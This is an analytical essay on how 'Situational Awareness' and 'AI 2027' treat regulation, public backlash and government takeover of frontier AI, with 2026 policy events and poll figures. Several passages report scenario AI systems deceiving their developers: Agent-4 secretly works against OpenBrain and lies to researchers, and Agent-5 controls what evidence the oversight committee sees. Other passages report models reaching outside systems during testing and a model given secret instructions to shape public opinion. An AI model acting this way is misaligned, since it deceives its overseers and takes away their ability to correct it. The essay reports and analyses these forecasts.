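# Regulation and public backlash in "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027"

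## What are the two scenarios, and what could slow AI down in them?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, forecast how the United States might build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, by about 2030. Both are scenarios, meaning concrete, dated stories of one possible future that readers can check against events. Both also predict that neither laws nor public hostility will hold back frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day, and the work on their successors) for long. How plausible that is depends partly on how firm the dates are, and partly on whether the usual kinds of rules would apply to the work at all.

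### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak, The New Atlantis reports in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Two months later he posted his series of essays and launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) put the series at 50,000 words and cautioned that it relies on "lots of speculation and projection". Aschenbrenner says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field "or SF-gossip". When he announced the series, he explained why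 he wrote it: "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI." As the head of an AGI fund, he gains when readers believe this, but the trend data behind his forecast come largely from outsiders, chiefly the research group Epoch AI.

In the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner extrapolates from past AI progress, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The computing power used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly threefold, and better algorithms added about as much again. Models also gained from "unhobbling", his word for changes such as tools and step-by-step reasoning that turn a chatbot into an agent able to work alone. These trends had taken models from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, which he compares to going from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. Four more years would multiply effective compute (raw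 power combined with algorithmic efficiency) by about 100,000, and he finds it "strikingly plausible" that models could then do an AI researcher's job by 2027. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, perhaps 100 million automated researchers make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. This is the intelligence explosion, a rapid speed-up that begins when AI systems do most AI research themselves. In his scenario, a government-led effort, "The Project", takes over the work by 2027 or 2028, the intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

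"Situational Awareness" considers only technical reasons the intelligence explosion might slow down. Companies might have too little computing power for experiments. The last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, which the paper estimates could delay the explosion by a couple of years. Good ideas might get harder to find, or algorithms might approach a ceiling. The paper concludes that none of these seems enough to "definitively slow things down".

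### "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. He was already known for a 2021 blog post that anticipated several later developments, including $100 million training runs and broad controls on chip exports. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team knew of no good scenarios that tried to play the story "all the way through".

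"AI 2027" was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, and then the draft was thrown away and the process repeated. The text drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance. The published version has two endings, which divide at a committee vote in October 2027. This procedure is much more elaborate than Aschenbrenner's, and it probably removes steps that no sensible official would take. But a tabletop exercise is better at showing how a few leaders would act than how an electorate would act over two years.

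"AI 2027" follows a fictional US company, OpenBrain, which builds its models to speed up AI research first and to serve customers second. The scenario measures the speedup as a multiplier on algorithmic progress: at 1.5, the company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 it has a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of the best human programmers faster and more cheaply, and the multiplier is 4. By June it is 10. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold. In the race ending, a superhuman AI researcher follows in August 2027 and superintelligence in December, nine months after the superhuman coder. That leaves little time to pass a contested law. Aschenbrenner puts superintelligence one or two years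 after the intelligence explosion begins, though he thinks it could take less than a year.

### How firm are the dates?

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". He also argues there at length that the country will need a government project, so readers have to separate his prediction from his case for it. Kokotajlo's team separated the two more clearly. *AI 2027* is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and the team made its recommendations in a different scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In that scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

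The year in the title of "AI 2027" was the team's most likely single year for AGI at publication, but its median dates were later. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, and it falls after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", with real events probably moving more slowly. The team also considered its forecast far better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and thought that progress during 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster.

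Since then the dates have moved later and then earlier. A July 2025 note on the scenario's website moved the median for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half. According to another note, in November 2025, 2027 had only ever been the most likely year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. Then coding agents improved faster than the team expected. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.) By August, the medians in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for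 Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. These estimates are rough, since the three forecasters' medians differ by more than two years even though they share a model and most of their evidence.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their team's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found quantitative progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, with most qualitative predictions on schedule. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best model scored 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved that to between mid-2028 and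 mid-2030. They later raised their estimate of the pace from 65% to about 75%, and by August 2026 to 70–90%.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and data center construction were raising that average, while "uplift", the speed-up AI gives to the people who build it, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. The objection matters because the intelligence explosion depends on uplift. The AI Futures Project, replying to similar comments from readers, explained that its starting estimate for early 2025 had been too high, which made the grade look worse than the trend. It also conceded that nobody has good measurements.

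Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a personal blog post, is a rougher check of "Situational Awareness". Dubach judged that by May 2026 most of the paper's predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track. Most of its political predictions were neither, though some of their deadlines had not yet passed.

The forecast dates moved earlier again in November 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR also guessed that AI itself now accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) to calculate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. On that measure, reality was five months ahead of "AI 2027". Three months earlier, under their most aggressive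 model, the chance of that speed had been less than 4%. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027.

That is a lot to conclude from one report about one company. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), noted that METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and that the public version of the report omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Mowshowitz's round-up of reactions, *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), includes forecasters who moved their dates earlier and many skeptics. Still, the evidence shifted toward the original story during 2026, and a reader who dismissed it after the February grading did so too early.

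All these revised dates estimate how soon the technology could arrive if nobody deliberately slowed it down. The August forecasts are "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", and the November ones assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". So even if the dates prove accurate, that would not show that regulation and public backlash fail to slow AI, because only the narratives support that claim.

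### What could slow frontier AI?

Congress or a state legislature can slow AI down by requiring safety tests, or by licensing or banning large training runs. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals push for immediate regulation in July 2027, once they realize they are losing, but by then OpenBrain has enough support from the president to ignore them. Courts can also order a company to stop or to pay damages, but only if someone with a case sues, and it is hard to sue over a system that nobody outside the company knows about.

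Local governments can reject data centers and the power lines that feed them. Frontier AI is vulnerable to this because it needs so much physical infrastructure. In "AI 2027", OpenBrain needs 6 gigawatts of power in 2026, and Aschenbrenner expects American electricity production to grow by tens of percent within the decade. But refusing a permit limits computing power only in later years, since existing data centers keep running. The extra speed during 2027 in "AI 2027" comes from algorithms, while computing power grows only at its normal rate, so local opposition would have to come early to matter much.

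Elections decide who holds the other powers, and they follow a fixed calendar. The decisive events in "AI 2027" all happen between the midterms of November 2026 and the presidential election of November 2028. On the slower schedule from the February grading, the run to superintelligence would start before the presidential election and end after it, which is one reason a delay of a year or two could change the politics.

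A treaty that also bound China could address the fear of falling behind. In "AI 2027", American diplomats look into one in August 2027. They reason that big data centers are hard to hide and that nuclear arms control offers a starting point, but the White House prefers to extend the American lead, and Chinese overtures don't lead to an agreement.

Of the actors who could slow AI down, the president can act fastest. In "AI 2027", OpenBrain tries to stay on good terms with the White House, which by February 2027 is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". The president might act under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the government could use the law to compel contracts and control the supply of computing power, which might amount to a ban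 on frontier training outside the centralized project. But in "AI 2027" the White House draws up plans to use the same law to speed up OpenBrain, by seizing the data centers of trailing companies and giving them to it. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

### Products and internal development

Whichever institution makes a rule, its effect depends heavily on whether it covers products or development. A rule on products takes effect when a company sells or releases a system. Examples include tests before launch, liability for harm to customers and age limits. A limit on development applies earlier, when a company trains a model or uses it internally for its own research without releasing it. Examples include a license for large training runs and a right to inspect unreleased models.

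In *AI 2027* the intelligence explosion happens inside OpenBrain. The company keeps its January 2027 model in-house, has a superhuman coder by March, and releases only a smaller version of that coder to the public, in July. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain defined deployment as external release, so the institute never sees the systems that do the research. A statute with the same definition would not cover them either. Secrecy also gives the public less reason for a backlash, since a model that nobody can buy has not yet replaced anyone outside the company.

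Rules on products could still slow research indirectly. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing, so a rule that cut its sales would also leave less money for research, unless investors or the state made up the difference. The gap between internal and public models has also been smaller than *AI 2027* implied. When a reader remarked that customers now seemed to get the best coding agents after only about a month, the AI Futures Project agreed. As long as companies release nearly every model they build, testing before launch covers most of what they develop. The AI Futures Project expects this to change because, according to the summary of *AI 2027*, a lag of a few months means an enormous difference in ability once AI automates research. The project's proposals of November 2026 therefore focus on development. They call for companies to give verified disclosures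 of how they allocate their computing power, and would slow frontier development by reallocating it.

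## Why does "Situational Awareness" expect a government takeover instead of a slowdown?

Like "AI 2027", "Situational Awareness" expects the decisive AI work to happen in secret, but it puts the government in charge of that work. In the chapter on The Project, Aschenbrenner says that most plans for governing AI, such as licenses for frontier systems and safety standards, make a "category error" by assuming that private companies will go on developing AI until they reach superintelligence. He finds it "an insane proposition" that Washington would allow this, because he expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in the world. He expects the government to step in, but leaves open when it will do so and how well it will manage.

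### From alarm to a national project

The argument starts with visible advances in AI, each of which would convince more scientists, executives and officials that superintelligence was close. Aschenbrenner expected the next shocking advances by 2025 or 2026, when AI would earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beat people with PhDs at solving problems. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents would be automating software engineering and other office work.

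Then officials become frightened, perhaps because AI helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems on its own, or because they discover that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading American labs. Aschenbrenner thinks that discovery is fairly likely to be a major part of the trigger. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington turns somber, and officials ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. The Project is under way by late 2026 at the earliest and 2028 at the latest. A few hundred core researchers move to a secure location, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster is built in record time.

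"Situational Awareness" expects a government takeover in large part because of spying. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could protect its models if stealing them became the top priority of Chinese intelligence. He argues that protection would take extreme vetting and constant monitoring of staff, along with physical defense of the data centers, and that only the government can provide all of that. He also objects to private command of superintelligence, because a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. He wants it under the same constitutional checks as the armed forces.

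Given these premises, a general slowdown looks like a mistake, because it would leave American models easy to steal and give China time to catch up. But that conclusion depends on the premises. An official who thought that the AI itself was the main danger, and China a lesser one, could accept every step up to the somber mood and then decide to stop AI development.

### What would The Project look like?

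Aschenbrenner expects the government to take control of the AI labs without using force. It might own them outright, but he thinks "a more suave orchestration" is more likely. The labs could remain private and become Defense Department contractors like Boeing and Lockheed Martin, with the government as their most important customer. They might also form a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. The labs would agree to merge "more or less voluntarily", much as AI companies made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

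Dubach describes this as a call for "the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history" and contrasts it with Aschenbrenner's professed faith in the private sector. The contrast is fair, but "nationalisation" is too strong for the version Aschenbrenner thinks most likely. He calls that version "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction in a footnote, because American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one. He also expects companies to sell civilian uses of superintelligence once the initial danger has passed, much as Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

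The reliance on Congress matters more than Aschenbrenner acknowledges. In another footnote, he notes that Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project. He doesn't want to repeat that, and he suggests that the Senate confirm The Project's key officials. But if Congress votes on trillions of dollars, it can also refuse or attach conditions, and its members have to face voters. Aschenbrenner assumes that alarm will lead Congress to provide the money, and he doesn't describe a vote that fails.

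### Covid and the Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner supports the forecast with two historical cases, the first of which is Covid. In late February 2020, he was buying masks and betting against the stock market while New York's mayor was still encouraging people to see Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than a tenth of GDP. He concludes that a government can ignore an exponential trend for a long time and then respond with enormous force once the threat is close.

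The Manhattan Project began even more slowly. After Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the government formed a committee on uranium, but Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for research, about $135,000 in today's money. The physicist Leo Szilard believed that the government's slowness delayed the work by at least a year. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort started in December 1941.

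Both cases support the claim that a government that responds late can still act suddenly, but they differ in the direction of that action. In much of the emergency response to Covid, governments closed schools, businesses and borders because ordinary activity was spreading the virus. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a halt to large training runs. Covid therefore fits a prediction that alarm will lead to a slowdown at least as well as it fits Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government takeover.

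Aschenbrenner could reply that Covid also produced an American crash program to develop vaccines, and that no foreign rival stood to gain a decisive weapon while Americans stayed at home. That is a good reply, but it means the prediction depends on the rivalry with China and gets little support from the speed of the Covid response. The Manhattan Project did involve a rival, but it also had advantages that The Project would lack. It was a secret wartime program, and there was no large uranium industry with shareholders and customers to absorb.

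### Why not regulation?

Aschenbrenner writes that regulation "may be appropriate in worlds in which AI develops more slowly". But he objects that regulators spend a few years on careful evaluations and then push standards through a bureaucracy. During an intelligence explosion, the situation would change every week, and nobody would know in advance what the problems were, let alone the solutions. He compares managing the explosion to fighting a war, in which somebody has to make decisions on ambiguous information.

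This is a strong argument against detailed technical rules, which could be obsolete before they took effect. It is weaker against a simple limit adopted beforehand, such as a cap on the computing power of a training run, since a cap doesn't require the regulator to understand each new model. It also has little bearing on the years before the explosion starts, when there would still be time to legislate.

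The leaders of The Project could still choose to slow down. Aschenbrenner thinks that competing companies would be tempted to race through the intelligence explosion, while a merged effort with a clear lead over China could "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems. He imagines leaders who see ambiguous warning signs and wonder whether to delay the next training run by three months. Intelligence reports then arrive that China has stolen the American models and is racing ahead, and he leaves the dilemma unresolved. A slowdown in this scenario would last months, and the few officials who chose it in secret could cancel it just as easily.

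### Where is the public?

Voters play almost no part in the government takeover that "Situational Awareness" predicts. The chapter places the fear of AI in the Pentagon and at congressional briefings. AI agents automate office jobs before The Project begins, but nobody organizes against them. Elections don't change the outcome either, because Aschenbrenner says the country will need the government to lead "regardless of the Administration".

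"Situational Awareness" mentions one case in which opposition stopped a technology. It says civilian nuclear power flourished in the 1960s and 1970s, "before environmentalists shut it down". That simplifies the history, since rising costs also ended many reactor projects, but the example fits poorly with a forecast that leaves out the public. Aschenbrenner might answer that he compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons, and that protests never stopped the weapons program. But nuclear weapons never depended on sales of electricity, whereas frontier AI companies pay for research partly with commercial revenue and need new power supplies in places where people live. Until Congress funds the work, public hostility to commercial AI could also hold back superintelligence.

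The chapter on the trillion-dollar cluster treats permits and climate pledges as obstacles the country has created for itself. Aschenbrenner proposes powering data centers with gas from the Marcellus shale, around Pennsylvania, despite those pledges. This recommendation doesn't explain why local residents or state regulators would go along with it.

### Does the forecast help to bring The Project about?

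Soon after the essay appeared, Gideon Futerman disputed Aschenbrenner's statement that his main claim was descriptive. Futerman drew on securitization theory, which studies how an issue becomes a matter of security. According to the theory, someone with authority declares that the issue threatens survival, and if the audience agrees, measures that were unthinkable become acceptable. The response also depends on whether people see a threat to their nation, which calls for military strength and a lead over rivals, or to humanity, which calls for mutual restraint.

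Futerman drew on Nathan Sears's research into how states responded to dangers such as nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. Sears found that efforts to protect humanity as a whole tended to fail when the great powers saw the danger as a national security issue. By Futerman's count, "Situational Awareness" mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Futerman concluded that the essay makes the race it predicts more likely and dismisses a pause with hardly any argument.

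The objection also applies to the three-month delay. If officials believe national survival depends on being first, they may never feel far enough ahead to slow down. Futerman pointed out that the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb program had failed, and that Americans in the Cold War feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.

Some evidence suggests the essay had influence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence "hit the mainstream" when Aschenbrenner published. A congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, later formally recommended one. Still, a forecast can encourage an outcome and also be right about it. Rivalry with China over AI was already government policy before the essay appeared in June 2024, as the 2022 export controls on advanced chips show. Futerman's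 argument is stronger against Aschenbrenner's claim that The Project is "inevitable", because if the choice depends partly on how experts describe the problem, officials could choose differently.

### Is a gradual takeover more likely?

In *Soft Nationalization*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng and Katzke (2024) agree that national security concerns will lead the government to intervene, but doubt that it will create a single project. They expect it to tighten its control step by step. They list thirteen sets of "policy levers", including closer oversight of the labs, security rules for staff, limits on research, control over computing power and government shareholdings. Officials would use whichever combination addressed their current concerns, and would take full ownership only as a last resort.

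Critics who doubt a takeover give mainly practical reasons. The AI industry had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had built their long-term plans around AI, so taking over their labs would destroy shareholder value and provoke enormous legal and political resistance. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* adds that armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet the government is only a customer for all of them.

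Aschenbrenner also expects contracts and agreed mergers, so the remaining disagreement is about whether the labs combine, and how quickly. A commenter on *Soft Nationalization* argued that a government worried enough about superintelligence would get around the legal and economic obstacles. A co-author replied that policymakers might need three to five years to become that worried, and would probably try some of the policy levers in the meantime. That sounds realistic for Washington, but it is a long time if the intelligence explosion takes only a year.

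Neither version predicts a slowdown. Cheng and Katzke think the United States will not choose to slow frontier AI unless an international agreement also binds rivals such as China. Still, gradual control would create more opportunity for a slowdown. A government that controlled computing power could use it to restrain the labs as well as to supply them, and voters would have several years to influence that choice.

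### What had Washington done by December 2026?

A June 2026 scorecard, two years after the essay, found growing national-security involvement in AI but no Project. It left that prediction open because the deadline had not passed. It marked as wrong Aschenbrenner's supporting claim that open-source AI would fade as companies kept their best methods secret, since open models were only about three to six months behind the leaders. If a rival can download something nearly as good a few months later, guarding American models does little more than delay that rival, though Aschenbrenner could answer that a few months might decide a war.

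By then the government had shown it was willing to pressure an AI company. Early in 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over military uses of AI, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how the dispute drew public attention to the question of state control. In June President Trump issued an executive order on the review of frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, which suggests that they did not see it as the start of a takeover.

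Then came a test of the idea that frightening demonstrations lead to The Project. Over the summer and early fall, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. This was a milder form of the autonomous hacking that Aschenbrenner had imagined. On September 29 the president and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later statements list under SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

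- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed

The accord is very light regulation. It creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The auditors report to the company's own board. But the accord goes further than many product rules by applying controls during training as well as after release. It also states that Congress or regulators might eventually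 turn the measures into law.

The task force that Trump announced on October 4 looks more like The Project, with an intelligence chief in charge and a stated aim of keeping America ahead, both close to what Aschenbrenner had in mind. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads the group, which also includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. They report to the president and the White House chief of staff. But Trump had not said what powers the group would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted. Its announced duties were to coordinate federal work and to consult companies, consumers and religious organizations, and it had no merged lab to run.

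On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed that by December 31 each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. These are ordinary corporate compliance measures, and none requires a company to delay a training run.

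At the same meeting, officials repeated their assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so the mood was not somber either. The leaps in capability that Aschenbrenner predicted had happened and the scares had begun, but the government had only asked for self-policing.

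Aschenbrenner's window for The Project runs until the end of 2028, and in both of his historical cases, what a government did just before it panicked was a poor guide to what it did next. The pace of the technology may be a larger problem for the order of events he predicted. He expected The Project to begin before the intelligence explosion, but Kokotajlo's team now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. The government could then end up stepping in only after the explosion had started, which Aschenbrenner thought would be "far more chaotic".

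## How does the race in "AI 2027" survive public disapproval?

In "AI 2027", the government steps in after the intelligence explosion has started, largely because the public has found out what OpenBrain is building. "AI 2027" gives voters a much larger part than "Situational Awareness" does, and it reports approval ratings at several points in the story. Americans dislike AI throughout 2027, but their dislike changes almost nothing until October.

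### From a protest to a leaked memo

In *AI 2027*, AI has begun to take jobs by late 2026, and 10,000 people protest against it in Washington. The stock market has risen 30% in a year. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases a cheap version of its superhuman coder, and companies almost stop hiring new programmers. OpenBrain's net approval among Americans is −35%, with 25% approving, 60% disapproving and 15% unsure. By August it is falling toward −40%.

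In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4, the company's new superhuman AI researcher, is secretly working against it. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times in October. The newspaper also reports that Agent-4 could help build bioweapons and automate most white-collar jobs. The article sets off a "massive backlash", which Chinese and Russian propaganda bots amplify. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and researchers, and many legislators say stopping AI is their top priority. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. One in five Americans now names AI as the country's most important problem.

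The economic damage at this point is modest. AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024 but has also created new ones, and unemployment has risen by only about one percentage point in a year. In the story, fear of losing work and the discovery that a company hid a dangerous system are enough to produce a backlash without mass unemployment.

### Why doesn't the anger stop OpenBrain?

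For most of 2027, the public doesn't know what there is to oppose. In January, only about 200 OpenBrain employees, 50 government officials, and Chinese spies know what the company's latest internal model can do. All 50 officials work for the White House or executive agencies, so nobody in Congress knows.

In a footnote, *AI 2027* explains why neither Congress nor the courts can stop the company: "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop." This is a very short argument for a claim the whole forecast depends on. The point about speed is the strongest, because by September Agent-4 is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and answering a subpoena takes longer than a week. The claim about being out of the loop looks weaker than it did in 2025, since Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, according to the AI Futures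 Project, though a hearing doesn't give senators access to unreleased models.

The states could act without Congress, but the same footnote suggests that the White House might help OpenBrain by overriding state laws. OpenBrain's rivals don't ask for regulation until July, when the president already supports OpenBrain.

The White House knows that AI is deeply unpopular, but it continues the race because officials believe they would otherwise "catastrophically lose to China". DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, is only two months behind. Officials offer the public job training and unemployment insurance, point to the booming stock market, and then concentrate on the arms race.

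After the leak, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off when the company's employees protest. Their success is a strange exception, because by June most of them could no longer contribute usefully to the research. If these employees can make the White House retreat, it is hard to see why an angry Congress with control of the budget can't.

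### Two votes of six to four

The White House responds to the backlash by creating the Oversight Committee, which includes OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees. The administration tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control but now has proper oversight. Worried researchers then ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence against the model is inconclusive, and that a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged DeepCent or negotiated a last-minute treaty.

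In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, partly because of "immense public pressure" and partly because its members fear that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers didn't intend. The two endings are identical up to the vote, including the leak and the polls, and they diverge because two of the ten members vote differently.

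Backlash therefore matters a great deal in "AI 2027", but only through those ten people's votes. Their decision separates the race ending, in which AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, from the slowdown ending, in which humanity survives. "AI 2027" doesn't indicate how much public anger it would take to change two votes, so we can't tell from it whether a somewhat larger backlash would make the slowdown likely.

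The public loses again a month later in the race ending. DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and China's leader offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans favor negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president that the country shouldn't stop when it is winning, and he agrees.

Fear of China doesn't easily explain this refusal. In August the White House kept racing because stopping alone would have handed China the lead, but a treaty would bind both countries. The president could reasonably doubt that China would comply, and in the slowdown ending each government does doubt that it could verify the other's honesty. But the stated reason in the race ending is that America is ahead. By then Agent-5, Agent-4's successor, is choosing what evidence the committee sees, so officials have grown more confident for bad reasons.

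### Why does the slowdown last only four months?

Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending, two months after the committee's vote, and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, six months after it, so the vote delays superintelligence by about four months. The delay is five months if counted from November 2027, when OpenBrain deploys Agent-5, which is already far better than any human at AI research.

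The delay is short because OpenBrain never stops doing research. After the vote in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside safety researchers. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies and persuade the company to shut it down. OpenBrain then trains Safer-1, which has to reason in plain English. Safer-1 speeds up algorithmic progress 20-fold, which is less than Agent-4's 70-fold but still five times the speedup OpenBrain had in March.

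The work on safety uses up OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent, so the president gets OpenBrain more computing power. In November he uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the advanced AI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain, and they sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. Its share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028 its Safer-3 model speeds up algorithmic progress 200-fold. Safer-4, the first superintelligence in this ending, follows in April.

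The president can do this only because the five chief executives cooperate. They accept token payments and don't sue, in exchange for joining the leadership of the merged project. In a footnote to the August passage where the White House first draws up the plan, "AI 2027" calls it a potential "political and legal nightmare" if the executives resist. Public pressure also ends up producing a merger that most protesters wouldn't consider a victory. People who wanted AI stopped instead see the government close five projects and give most of their computing power to the sixth.

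Diplomats consider a joint pause in December 2027, and both countries have been working on ways to enforce one. They reach no agreement because neither government wants to be seen giving in.

The four-month delay depends on the scenario's premises, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate of how long a hostile public could hold AI back. Kokotajlo's team wrote the race ending first, then added the other branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, including a Chinese rival two months behind. With a rival a year behind, or a treaty that both sides could verify, the same 6–4 vote might lead to a much longer delay.

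### How the public comes round

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's net approval has recovered to about −20% by March 2028, during the presidential primaries. Most voters still want AI to stop, but every candidate promises some combination of beating China and staying safe, and none promises to stop AI. This is one of the least convincing steps in *AI 2027*. Politicians usually compete for a position that most voters hold, and *AI 2027* doesn't explain why no candidate takes this one.

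In May the president announces that superhuman AI exists, and a smaller version of Safer-4 is released to the public with secret instructions to improve how people feel about AI. Both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job. In July the United States and China sign a treaty, to Americans' relief. The vice president, who was trailing badly in March, leads by five points in September and wins easily in November. "AI 2027" attributes the recovery to the treaty, a slower arms buildup and more openness from the government, but leaves open how much the AI's persuasion contributed.

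Opinion changes even faster in the race ending. By the 2027 holidays the economy is booming, every phone has impressive new apps, and people who warned of disaster have lost credibility because no disaster has happened. Agent-5 later manages job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced.

In both endings of "AI 2027", superintelligence arrives before the 2028 election and then helps shape voters' opinions. Public disapproval can therefore constrain OpenBrain only until superintelligence starts to influence those opinions, which happens by the end of 2027 in the race ending.

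### How do real polls compare?

Americans had clearly turned against AI by the end of 2026, but the size of the margin depends on the question:

- In an NBC News poll of registered voters in late February and early March, 26% viewed AI favorably and 46% negatively, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The net figure is −20%.
- Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% more good than harm, a net figure of −21%.
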